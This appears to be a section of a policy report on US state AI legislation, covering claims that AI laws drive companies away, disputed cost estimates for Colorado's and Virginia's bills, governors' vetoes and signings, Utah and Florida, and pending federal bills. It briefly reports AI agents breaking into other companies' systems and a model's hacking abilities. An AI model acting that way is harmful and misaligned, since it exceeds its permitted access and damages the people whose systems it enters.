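An AI law can drive a company out of a state only if leaving frees the company from the law. Colorado's 2024 act, like Connecticut's 2025 bill, applied to companies "doing business in this state", and it protected Colorado residents (see the text marked up by the software trade group BSA, 2024). A lender that moved from Denver to Dallas would still have owed the same duties to its Colorado borrowers.

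Opponents of these laws have themselves argued that the laws reach businesses outside the state. The Consumer Technology Association complained in 2024 that the obligations in Connecticut's bill "would reach far beyond Connecticut", according to Lazzaro. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that the strictest state laws bind national businesses "no matter where they're headquartered".

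A company can avoid a state law by keeping a product out of the state. Google did not offer its art selfie match, which paired users' photographs with paintings, in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy law, according to American Action Forum's *The Price of Privacy*. That is a loss for people in Illinois, but governors usually describe a different one, in which offices close. A company can also give up a novelty feature more easily than a whole market for hiring or lending software.

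Technology founders do move when leaving a state lets them avoid its law. California's proposed billionaire tax would take a one-time 5 percent of the wealth of residents with at least $1 billion. Fortune (2026) counted six of the state's 214 billionaires who had reportedly left before the cutoff date. Together they would have owed about $27 billion. Leaving could save them money because the tax depended on where they lived. An AI law that depends on where customers live gives a company no similar reason to leave.

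The threat to leave is more credible when a state regulates physical sites such as data centers. Vermont's H.727 would have required data centers of 20 megawatts or more to undergo a full review under Act 250, the state's land-use law, and to sign a ten-year contract with their utility to protect other customers from higher bills. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 28 May 2026, citing the "broader message" it might send. The next day the House voted 83 to 52 to override him, seven votes short of two-thirds, after Republicans who had supported the bill changed their votes. This account comes from *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto* (James, 2026), written by the Democrat who chairs the House energy committee and backed the bill.

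A developer can avoid Vermont's rules by building in New Hampshire, so Scott had better grounds to fear losing investment than a governor who rejects a law on software does. But most of the harms James wanted to prevent, such as heavy water use and the loss of farmland, would move to New Hampshire too. When an AI company moves its headquarters, by contrast, its customers in the old state face the same risks as before.

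### California's AI industry since SB 53

California is the best place to check whether AI laws make frontier developers leave. The leading American ones have their headquarters there, and so far they have expanded under SB 53, which has applied to them since January 2026.

California start-ups raised 46.9 percent of US venture capital in 2023, 54.2 percent in 2024 and 62 percent in 2025, according to Axios (2026). Their share of deals stayed close to 31 percent, so the extra money went mostly to very large deals. The 2025 total was $191.2 billion, according to the venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA (2026). By the summer of 2026, California companies had raised about $366 billion that year, more than three times as much as companies in the other 49 states combined, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026).

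Anthropic and OpenAI account for half of California's venture capital total, according to Government Technology's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn't Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026). Without them, the state would have raised about $183 billion, against at most $122 billion elsewhere, which is still at least 60 percent of the combined amount. The article also puts California's overall share at around 90 percent, but its statement that the state raised three times as much as the rest implies 75 percent.

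The companies are renting space as well as raising money. San Francisco's office vacancy rate fell from 34.7 percent to 29.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the largest drop in the country, and AI firms drove much of it (*SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand*, The Real Deal, 2026). Anthropic, which SB 53 covers, had 17,000 square feet in the city in 2023 and now has nearly a million, including a building on a 13-year lease. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026 (Kaufman, *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*, 2026). A company planning to leave California because of its regulators would be unlikely to sign a 13-year lease there.

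These figures do not rule out harm from SB 53, because the AI boom would have lifted California's economy with or without the law, and growth might have been faster without it. SB 53 is also a poor test of the fears about SB 1047 because its duties are light. But the figures are hard to reconcile with predictions that any frontier AI law would drive AI companies out of the state.

One sign does point to movement away from the Bay Area. *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reported in December 2026 that New York had passed the Bay Area in fund closings by emerging managers (newer venture capital investors) for the first time in 20 years. These managers are investors rather than AI developers, and New York has its own frontier AI law, so they were probably not trying to avoid regulation.

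### Estimating the cost of Colorado's 2024 law

The estimate that opponents have quoted from Colorado to Washington comes from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank that favors free enterprise. The institute used REMI, a model that estimates how a change in one part of a state's economy affects jobs and output in the rest. It ran the model with several assumptions about SB 24-205 and got very different results.

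| What the institute assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital falls by 17 percent | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture capital falls by 39.6 percent | 764 | $143 million |
| The whole technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40 percent | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Employers spend more on technology for human resources | 1,480 | $171 million |
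| Production costs rise by 1 percent in six industries | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

The institute based its estimate of 328 lost jobs on a projected drop in venture capital. It expected Colorado's GDP to grow by $28 billion in 2026 and assumed that the state attracts $10,426 in venture capital for every $1 million of GDP, so this growth would normally bring in another $292 million. Economists studying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, had found that venture deals fell by at least 17 percent after it took effect. The institute applied that 17 percent to the $292 million, which gives a shortfall of about $50 million in the first year. The same economists found that the average deal raised 39.6 percent less money, and using that number instead gives a shortfall of about $116 million and 764 lost jobs. The institute called this second estimate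 more likely. Those 764 jobs equal about 3 percent of the 22,100 jobs Colorado added in 2024.

The institute then applied roughly the same 40 percent to the entire technology sector, which it says produces a fifth of the state's GDP. Its estimate of job losses rose fortyfold, to 30,359. But the 39.6 percent measured how much less money young European companies raised in a typical deal, not how much an established company's output falls. Much of the technology sector also makes products that have nothing to do with hiring, lending or housing. The institute defended the step by calling lost venture capital the "tip of the iceberg", but it offered no evidence of how large the other losses would be.

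The 1 percent rise in production costs is also an assumption. The institute chose it partly because data were scarce and described it as highly conservative. Its own figures on human resources suggest otherwise. It cites the research firm Gartner's finding that companies spend about 1.5 percent of their operating expenses on human resources, and that technology takes 8.4 percent of that budget. Consider a company with $10 million in operating expenses:

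- It spends about $150,000 a year on human resources, which at Gartner's average of $2,810 per employee means a staff of about 53, just above the law's small business exemption.
- About $12,600 of that goes on technology.
- If the law raised this technology spending by 10 percent, the top of the institute's range, the company would pay another $1,260 a year.
- A 1 percent rise in all its costs would be $100,000 a year, about 80 times as much.

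The $1,260 is almost certainly too low for a company writing its first impact assessment. It also leaves out the systems that a bank or hospital uses on its customers or patients, which would have had to be assessed too. But for the institute's headline number to be right, a company would have to spend two-thirds as much on complying with one AI law as on its whole human resources function, every year. That could be true of a few heavy users of scoring software, but it is hard to believe of six entire industries, including every real estate agency and school.

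The larger numbers were repeated more widely than the smaller ones. An opinion piece that the Colorado Chamber reposted as *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cited the 30,000 jobs but not the 764. Crenshaw and Richards extended the institute's method to the whole country and estimated losses of 92,000 to 713,000 jobs. They based the higher figure on a 1 percent fall in productivity that they said the institute "projects". The institute had taken the 1 percent from a Florida study and noted that the study had assumed it.

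The institute acknowledged that it also left out most effects on consumers. If a lender finds and fixes a faulty scoring system and an applicant gets a loan as a result, both are better off, but neither gain appears in the model.

### Virginia's estimates, and what governments expected to pay

In Virginia, the trade group Chamber of Progress estimated that complying with HB 2094 would cost $290 million. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, used the estimate to urge a veto in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025). He valued the state's AI sector at $1.71 billion, so the cost would equal 17 percent of that value. The estimate may include costs to landlords, banks and others outside the sector, but nobody can check because Kovacevich did not explain how the group calculated it.

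HB 2094 would have reduced compliance costs by letting a company use one impact assessment for several comparable systems, as Ogletree Deakins explained. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed the bill, warned of "devastating consequences" for data centers and cited the 74,000 jobs they support, although the bill did not regulate data centers.

Official estimates are much smaller because they cover only what the state would spend. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) estimated that the attorney general would need two lawyers and a paralegal, at $425,475 a year. For Colorado's law, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) concluded that the state needed no new money at first.

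The Colorado note contains something close to a deployer's own estimate, because state agencies that used AI would also have had to comply. The Judicial Department asked for $673,957 and the equivalent of 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly for probation services. It assumed the law covered any work done by a computer instead of a human. The legislature's analysts thought the law's definition of AI was narrower and set the request aside. This disagreement supports the industry's complaint that the law was unclear. If the state's own courts could not tell what it covered, a 60-person company would have struggled too, and might have paid a lawyer to find out.

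### What happened after privacy laws

The best evidence on start-ups comes from the GDPR research that the Common Sense Institute borrowed. The economists have since updated it, and the National Bureau of Economic Research summarizes their results in *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). The economists studied 97,717 venture deals in the United States and 24 EU countries from 2014 to 2019. They compared the change in European deals with the change in American ones, which helps separate the law's effect from a worldwide boom or slump.

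After enforcement of GDPR began in May 2018, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent, or about $1.6 billion a year. Investors based in the EU did not cut back by a statistically significant amount. The declines were largest for companies that work with data and for new ventures that had never raised money before. The drop in American investment became smaller over time. Two of the economists who reported these findings, Jian Jia and Liad Wagman, acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a policy research group.

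These findings suggest that a law can discourage investment in local companies even when it also covers foreign ones. GDPR applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so in principle American investors could not avoid it by backing an American company with European customers, but they still backed fewer European companies. This is probably because young European companies sell mainly to Europeans, which makes them more exposed to the law, and because American investors found it harder to judge a business under unfamiliar rules. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors became less likely to lead a deal or invest alone, which fits the second explanation.

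A state AI law should have a smaller effect than GDPR. A start-up in Denver can sell to the whole country, so it is not much more exposed to Colorado's law than a rival in Austin, and American investors can read a Colorado statute easily enough. GDPR also covers nearly every business that handles personal data, while SB 24-205 covered only consequential decisions. But the finding about new ventures probably does apply to state laws, because a company has to write its first set of compliance documents whatever its size. If that costs $50,000, a company with $100 million in revenue spends 0.05% of it, and one with $500,000 spends 10%.

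For frontier AI laws the comparison hardly matters, because their heaviest duties fall only on large frontier developers.

Privacy rules have also helped some companies. *Privacy regulation and fintech lending* (Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023) compared online lenders with banks before and after California's 2018 consumer privacy law, which gave people more control over their data. It found that mortgage applications shifted towards the online lenders. People seem to have become more willing to share their data, and with better data the lenders offered lower interest rates, though they also rejected more applicants. Some people might also be more willing to apply through an automated system if they could appeal to a human, but no one has tested this.

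### Do different state laws multiply the cost?

The patchwork argument holds only if the work a company does for one state is of little use in another. Suppose an impact assessment costs $20,000 and ten states require one. A company that can use the same document everywhere pays $20,000. If each additional state makes it redo a tenth of the work, it pays $38,000. If every state requires a new assessment in its own format, it pays $200,000. The cost therefore depends much more on how legislators write the laws than on how many states pass them.

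Some legislators have tried to keep compliance costs low. The frontier AI laws share most of their definitions. Virginia's HB 2094 would have let companies submit assessments they had completed for an equivalent law elsewhere, as its supporters pointed out in *Victory in Virginia*. Youngkin vetoed the bill anyway, and the clause does not seem to have softened business opposition.

Crenshaw and Richards argue instead that national companies end up following the strictest state's law everywhere. If so, a company pays to meet one strict standard rather than 50 different ones. That could still be expensive, and people in the other 49 states could fairly object that they never voted for the legislators who wrote it. But this argument contradicts the patchwork complaint that costs multiply with each new law. Costs do multiply when laws conflict, as with the age-check rules that Matt Schruers criticized.

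The Chamber also cites a survey in which 65 percent of small businesses said they worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and a third said they would cut back their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's. The owners were predicting their reactions to laws that many of them would never have to follow. Crenshaw and Richards give the example of a coffee shop that wants to expand into other states, but Colorado's law would have required almost nothing of the shop if it used AI to write its advertisements.

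### A reputation for hostility

An AI law could hurt a state even if it cost companies very little, because founders and investors might take it as a sign of what the legislature will do next. This would matter only if the law worsened their view of the state beyond the effect of its taxes, housing costs and other regulations. Colorado is the obvious place to look for evidence of this.

At least 98 companies have left Colorado or chosen another state over it since 2019, taking 13,600 jobs, according to a chamber of commerce study covered in Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* (2026). Of those companies, 27 did so in 2025. The state has lost 70 public company headquarters since 2022 and gained 36. Palantir, its largest public company, announced in February 2026 that it would move to Miami.

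The Colorado Sun found that several departures on the list of 98 had little to do with the state's laws. The cheesemaker Leprino Foods was listed for closing a plant in California and opening one in Texas. The solar company Meyer Burger dropped its plans for Colorado Springs after a major customer went bankrupt. Techstars, which invests in start-ups, moved its headquarters to New York to be closer to funding and talent. The chamber itself put most of the blame on environmental and labor rules.

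The AI law did add to the complaints. Axios' *Colorado leaders warn of a "deteriorating" business climate* (2026) reported that more than 230 business and community leaders signed an open letter in April 2026 warning that the foundation of Colorado's technology leadership was "deteriorating". Many of them opposed the AI law. Dan Caruso, an investor who often speaks for the group, told The Colorado Sun that the problem was the cumulative effect of many policies, including rules on land use.

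The other evidence doesn't tie Colorado's weaker position to the AI law in particular either. Colorado was in the top ten of CNBC's ranking of states for business for 15 years, then came 11th in 2023, before the law existed. It fell to 16th in 2024 and returned to 11th in 2025, with the law still on the books. A year after its forecast, the Common Sense Institute (2026) blamed the state's weaker position on business and living costs, taxes and population loss. But Polis, who signed the leaders' letter, said "far more" companies were arriving than leaving, according to PYMNTS.

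Some of the bad publicity came from the law's opponents and from Polis himself. Within weeks of Polis's signing letter, Richards quoted it for the U.S. Chamber as a warning to other states. Investors who had never read SB 24-205 could easily have learned from the governor who signed it that it was bad for business. The claim about reputation is therefore plausible but partly self-fulfilling, and the evidence from Colorado can't separate the law's effects from those of the campaign against it.

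### Should an economic development agency have a say?

Connecticut's DECD is the clearest example of an economic development agency opposing an AI bill in public. In April 2026 Eve Lieberman, director of Colorado's equivalent, the Office of Economic Development and International Trade, answered the chamber's list of departures by pointing to 160 companies that had chosen Colorado since 2019 with the help of a state tax credit. The office expects them to create almost 43,000 jobs. She was defending the state's record, not the AI law, and the office's jobs figure isn't directly comparable with the chamber's because it counts jobs that companies have yet to create. Colorado's fiscal analysts did not list her office among the agencies they contacted about SB 24-205.

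Illinois's commerce department took no visible part in the debate over SB 315. It is unclear what the agencies in California, New York and Virginia told their governors about the main AI bills. Connecticut may be unusual only because its commissioner testified.

There are good reasons to hear from these agencies. Their staff talk to companies that are choosing between states, including small companies that can't afford a lobbyist. They can ask a company why it left and check whether a threatened departure happened. If a state were losing investment because of an AI law, they would probably be the first to notice.

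The case against deferring to economic development agencies is that they hear from companies with a reason to exaggerate. A company that wants a tax credit gains by seeming ready to leave, and an official who spends the year negotiating with such companies may come to believe the threat. The agencies also have no particular expertise in discrimination or biological weapons. Their objections to a bill deserve more weight when they concern something the agencies can count than when they concern whether the bill is needed.

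Colorado's fiscal note could be a model for considering an agency's estimate without treating it as final. The Judicial Department submitted a number, and the legislature's nonpartisan staff published it with the assumption behind it and explained why they disagreed. A state could treat economic forecasts the same way. Dan O'Keefe would then have had to put a figure on the "chilling effect" he predicted in Connecticut in 2025, and someone without a stake in recruiting companies would have checked it before legislators voted.

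## Which kinds of AI law governors have accepted

Governors had little hard evidence for their warnings about jobs, so the provisions they signed or refused show their objections better than the warnings do. Of the 16 main AI bills in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia, California, New York and Illinois, governors signed nine and vetoed five, and Lamont stopped the other two with veto threats. Newsom decided seven of the 16.

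### The provisions compared

The table sorts the contents of those bills by type. It counts a provision as cut if legislators removed it before the bill's final vote.

| Provision | Vetoed, threatened or cut | Signed | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care or liability for harm | Connecticut (threat May 2024, cut May 2025); California SB 1047 (veto September 2024); Virginia (veto March 2025) | Colorado (May 2024); California, for children's chatbots (October 2025 and September 2026) | Colorado repeal (May 2026) |
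| Bar on risky releases | California SB 1047 (veto September 2024); California, for children's chatbots (veto October 2025) | New York (December 2025), on a promise to remove it | New York removal (March 2026) |
| Shutdown capability | California SB 1047 (veto September 2024) | None | California recommendation (November 2026) |
| Third-party audit | California SB 1047 (veto September 2024); New York (cut by June 2025); California SB 53 (cut by September 2025) | Illinois (July 2026, starting in 2028); California, for children's chatbots (September 2026) | California recommendation for frontier developers (November 2026) |
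| Published safety plan | California SB 1047 (veto September 2024) | California (September 2025); New York (December 2025); Illinois (July 2026, starting in 2028) | New York rewrite on California's model (March 2026) |
| Incident reports to the state | California SB 1047 (veto September 2024); Connecticut, for discrimination (cut May 2025) | Colorado, for discrimination (May 2024); California (September 2025); New York (December 2025); Illinois (July 2026) | Colorado repeal (May 2026); California recommendation of a 48-hour deadline (November 2026) |
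| Whistleblower protection | California SB 1047 (veto September 2024); New York (cut by June 2025) | California (September 2025); Connecticut (May 2026); Illinois (July 2026) | None |
| Impact or risk assessments by companies that use AI or offer chatbots | Virginia (veto March 2025); Connecticut (cut May 2025) | Colorado (May 2024); California, for children's chatbots (September 2026) | Colorado repeal (May 2026) |
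| Notices to the people affected | Virginia (veto March 2025); Connecticut (threat 2025); California, for workers (veto October 2025); New York, on accuracy (veto November 2026) | Colorado (May 2024); Connecticut, for employment (May 2026); California, for discipline and dismissal (September 2026) | Colorado kept them (May 2026) |

Governors have most consistently accepted transparency duties that apply to a few very large companies. Within ten months of one another, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois law, notes that the three laws focus on reporting rather than limiting what companies may develop or release.

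Duties that apply to many ordinary businesses fared much worse. From January 2027, none of the 16 bills will require a bank, landlord or employer to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination or to write an impact assessment. Only Colorado enacted those duties, and it repealed them before any company had to show that it had complied.

Governors accepted some regulation of ordinary businesses, though. Colorado's replacement law is broader than the 2024 law in some ways, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. It drops the exemptions for banks and credit unions and probably covers decisions in which software plays a smaller part. The legislature removed rules on how a company manages its own systems but kept rules on what it must tell the people it turns down.

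The law firm Goodwin expects many companies to do much of the abandoned testing anyway, because they will have to explain unfavorable decisions and can no longer use a contract to pass the cost of a discrimination claim to a supplier. This is plausible for a large lender with a legal department, but less so for a landlord with 60 employees that has never faced such a claim.

Notice requirements failed when they covered too much harmless software, as with California's SB 7 and New York's accuracy warnings. Connecticut's 2025 bill fits this pattern less well. It applied only to consequential decisions, and its duty of care had already been removed, but Governor Lamont would not accept it.

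Laws on children's chatbots are the main exception to governors' preference for transparency requirements. California's SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures against specified harms and undergo independent audits, and it lets families sue. In 2024 Newsom rejected both a duty of reasonable care and independent audits for frontier developers. Governors may treat chatbot laws differently because the companies that offer chatbots to children are easier to identify than users of scoring software, and because people understand a parent's account of a child's death more easily than a forecast about biological weapons.

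Audit requirements gained acceptance fastest. They failed three times between September 2024 and September 2025, and Illinois enacted one ten months later. California almost enacted one first. CSIS found that legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The Illinois requirement is much milder than the one Newsom vetoed.

### Testing the explanations

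**The bill's content** explains most of the outcomes in the table. In four disputes, over Connecticut's SB 2 and California's bills on frontier models, workplace software and children's chatbots, sponsors tried again after the governor refused a bill. Each time, the governor then signed a version that exposed companies to less legal risk. CSIS likewise concluded that the most demanding proposals failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. But content doesn't explain why Newsom wanted shutdown rules in November 2026 after vetoing a milder version two years earlier.

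**A template already in force in another state** helped some bills, but only when it had light requirements. Virginia's bill closely followed Colorado's law, and Youngkin vetoed it. Connecticut's 2025 bill also followed Colorado's law, while Colorado's own governor was asking for changes to it. Newsom signed SB 53, which had no state template, and its text then made agreement easier in New York and Illinois. A template seems to affect what a law says more than whether a governor will accept it.

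**Support from AI companies** is by itself a poor predictor of whether a governor will accept a bill. Microsoft and IBM favored Connecticut's bill in 2024, and Lamont still threatened a veto. Newsom signed SB 53 over the objections of some of the largest companies. OpenAI's support mattered more in Illinois, where the trade groups were attacking the audit as unworkable. Crowell points out that OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the three states' laws on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. A company that already meets a requirement has little reason to oppose it, and may gain if its competitors have to meet it too. OpenAI may also have endorsed SB 315 partly because it expected the bill to pass.

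**Safety incidents** explain some of the changes in 2026. Charlie Bullock of LawAI traces a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Illinois passed its audit requirement the next month, and Newsom revived shutdown rules after AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer. These events can't explain the frontier laws that Newsom and Hochul had signed by December 2025. They also didn't help high-risk AI laws, probably because a hacking incident isn't evidence of bias in lending software. Colorado repealed its duty of care in May 2026, just as frontier rules were gaining support.

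**The governor's party** can't explain much in these six states because only one of the governors, Youngkin, was a Republican. Democrats issued four of the five vetoes and both threats. The effect of ambition is also hard to test, because Newsom was a likely presidential candidate when he signed bills in 2026 but already had a national profile when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. By 2026, however, President Trump opposed state AI laws, so signing one had become a way for a Democratic governor to defy him.

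Federal pressure therefore probably helped AI bills in some Democratic states. Lamont, Polis, Pritzker and Newsom all signed AI laws after Trump's December 2025 order, though the one Polis signed scaled back Colorado's earlier law. Republican-led states are a better test of whether the pressure could stop a bill.

### Utah and Florida

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who argued at the December 2026 panel that states can test approaches for Congress, sponsored Utah's HB 286, which closely resembled California's SB 53. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the bill as introduced on 19 January, would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents to the state's AI office and protect whistleblowers. It used California's thresholds for a catastrophe. It also would have required child protection plans covering risks from chatbots with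 at least a million monthly users.

On 27 January, the Utah House committee on economic development and workforce services voted 8 to 0 to recommend a revised version of the bill (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Connecticut's economic development agency, which also dealt with growth and jobs, had opposed a much broader bill, but the Utah committee's members had no recorded objection to this one.

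In a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs said it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks without offering any change that would satisfy them. The bill never received a final vote.

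Fiefia said the memo stopped the bill (NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026)). UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo a few days before the House set the bill aside. But FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists the House as setting it aside on 5 February, a week before the date on the memo, so the memo can't have caused the first delay. The earlier conversations might have, if House leaders had heard about them by then. The memo probably made it harder to revive the bill before the session ended in March. Melissa McKay, an advocate for the bill, said the memo created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)).

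Governor Spencer Cox signed HB 276, a law on fake intimate images and on standards for tracing where digital content came from, on 24 March, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026). It was narrower than HB 286, which he never had to decide on. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states telling the federal government what to do on national security, PYMNTS reported. This is a weak objection to HB 286, which placed its duties on companies and excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

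Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted an AI law, but the House refused to pass one. He said of AI that "there needs to be a way to pull the plug" (WUSF, 2026), and he backed SB 482, which he called an AI Bill of Rights. According to FSU College of Law's *AI Governance*, the bill would have required parental consent before minors used companion chatbots, required that users be told when they were talking to AI, and limited government contracts with certain AI vendors.

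The Florida Senate passed SB 482 by 35 votes to 2 in early March. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican like DeSantis, would not bring it up because he thought the federal government should handle the issue. DeSantis then called a special session for April with AI on the agenda. The Senate passed a refiled bill 37 to 1 on 28 April (Costeines (2026), in *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). Perez declined again, this time because nobody had filed an AI bill in the House before the session began (Mitchell (2026), in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*). The bill died in the House the next day.

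Deference to Washington may not have been Perez's only reason for opposing the bill. *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) describes the House under Perez as staunchly opposed to most of DeSantis's ideas, so it might have rejected the bill even without a White House position to cite.

Both bills stopped before they reached a governor, so a count of vetoes would not include them. More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on 3 March asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes (FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026)). That would be harsher than anything the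 six governors have signed.

### Comparing the results with the bargaining model

In Cameron's account of veto bargaining, a legislature that wants a strict law passes the strictest bill the governor will accept, and vetoes happen mainly when legislators misjudge the governor. Maroney's narrowing of his Connecticut bill until Lamont would sign it fits this account well, as do the veto of SB 1047 and the bargaining over the RAISE Act.

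Colorado fits less well. On the scale used earlier in this report, the governor's ideal is 4 and the legislature's is 10. If Polis signed a law at 8, he would then veto anything stricter and the legislature would refuse anything looser, because either change would move the law further from that side's ideal. The law should have stayed at 8 unless one side changed its mind. It stayed there through two failed attempts to revise it in 2025, but in May 2026 the legislature voted almost unanimously to replace it with a weaker one.

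One likely reason is that the 10 was more accurate for Rodriguez than for his colleagues. Many Democrats were willing to accept less by 2026, and he could hold them off only while he controlled the text. The federal lawsuit also meant that the state would have to pay to defend the law if it stayed at 8. The model leaves out both changes because it assumes that preferences are fixed and that keeping the current law costs nothing.

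Another assumption of the model is that the governor is the one holding back a stricter legislature. If the 2026 incidents instead moved Newsom's ideal to 9, and SB 53 left current law at 2, he would sign anything up to 16, and a legislature at 10 could pass the law it wanted. The obstacle would then be someone else, such as a committee chair or the next governor. DeSantis was in this position in Florida. If Perez's ideal was the current law, no AI bill could pass the House, even though DeSantis wanted one.

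A single scale of strictness also does not distinguish a demanding law from a broad one. An audit of five companies and a notice from 50,000 employers might cost the same in total. Yet governors found the audit easier to accept once leading developers had endorsed it, whereas the employers have chambers of commerce in every legislative district.

### Few cases, and bills softened in advance

Sixteen bills are too few to show which explanations are right, because several often predict the same outcome. In Illinois, the template, the companies' endorsements, the recent news about Mythos and Pritzker's interest in defying Trump all made him more likely to sign. The cases are also not independent, since legislators copied text from one another's bills, the same companies lobbied in several states, and Newsom made seven of the decisions.

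Sponsors also gave up provisions before any governor could refuse them. The Carnegie Endowment noted in summer 2025 that the frontier AI bills following the SB 1047 veto left out developer liability, partly in response to the controversy over that bill. Hochul never had to reject an audit requirement because New York's legislators had already removed it. Counting vetoes therefore understates the effect of a governor's likely opposition, but nobody can say by how much. ABC News found the same pattern nationally in June 2026, as legislators followed vetoes with more targeted AI bills.

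The choice of states also matters because all six had public disputes and well-documented bills. Utah's case became known because someone gave the White House's letter to a reporter, and similar pressure elsewhere might never have become public. Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S 2630, which CSIS studied, would be useful tests. The Michigan bill would require audits and cover some models that cost as little as $5 million to train, while the Massachusetts bill is closer to SB 53. Both were still in earlier stages when CSIS finished its study in June 2026.

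### What the signed frontier laws leave uncovered

No signed state law sets a minimum safety standard for frontier models, lets an official stop a dangerous release, or requires a developer to be able to shut its model down. Frontier developers must say what they plan to do about catastrophic risk, and Illinois will check whether they followed through. Companies still mostly decide for themselves whether their plans are adequate.

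The definitions leave other gaps. Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws count a catastrophe only if the deaths or damage come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to attack 40 hospitals over several months and caused $50 million in damage at each, the total would be $2 billion. But a developer could argue that its framework did not need to address the risk because no single incident came near the $1 billion threshold. Most types of incident also have to cause actual harm before they must be reported, so a near miss can go unreported.

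The computing threshold of 10^26 operations excludes some capable models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026, and only three above 10^26. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on models from 10^25 upwards. Analysts cited by Crowell project that about 30 models will cross the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But the heaviest American duties will still depend on revenue.

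The state laws do not cover large-scale manipulation of the public, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does. No state has enacted limits on AI systems that design their own successors. None of the frontier laws gives victims of a catastrophe a right to damages, so they would have to rely on ordinary liability law. New York's law still has no whistleblower section of its own, although whistleblowers may be the most likely source of information about risks that a company leaves out of its published documents.

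### How the pending federal bills would treat state laws

Congress could fill some of these gaps or stop states from doing so. Its proposals have changed sharply during 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft was stricter than the state laws in several respects. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that large developers would have faced audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million.

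Bullock thought the bill was the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would have displaced so much state law. A strict federal bill is not necessarily a gain, because its penalties are useful only if a federal agency enforces them. If the agency had not done so, states could not have stepped in during the three years.

Obernolte and Trahan followed in July with the FRONTIER Act. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, said it would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Obernolte). According to Capitol Releases, AVERI called it the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, companies might have had a period with no binding rules.

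By December the leading proposals had dropped this approach. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would all set minimum requirements and leave stronger state laws in force. If Congress required developers to report an incident within 72 hours, California could still require a report within 48.

The proposals also contain provisions that governors had refused. MONITOR would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards, let the commerce secretary block a release, and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let a federal agency require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of SAFE's measures would not start for 18 months, so state laws would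 remain the main binding rules until then.

The Trump America AI Act, a Republican-branded Senate discussion draft from March 2026, also addresses liability and would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. It would preempt some state rules but explicitly allow states to adopt stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

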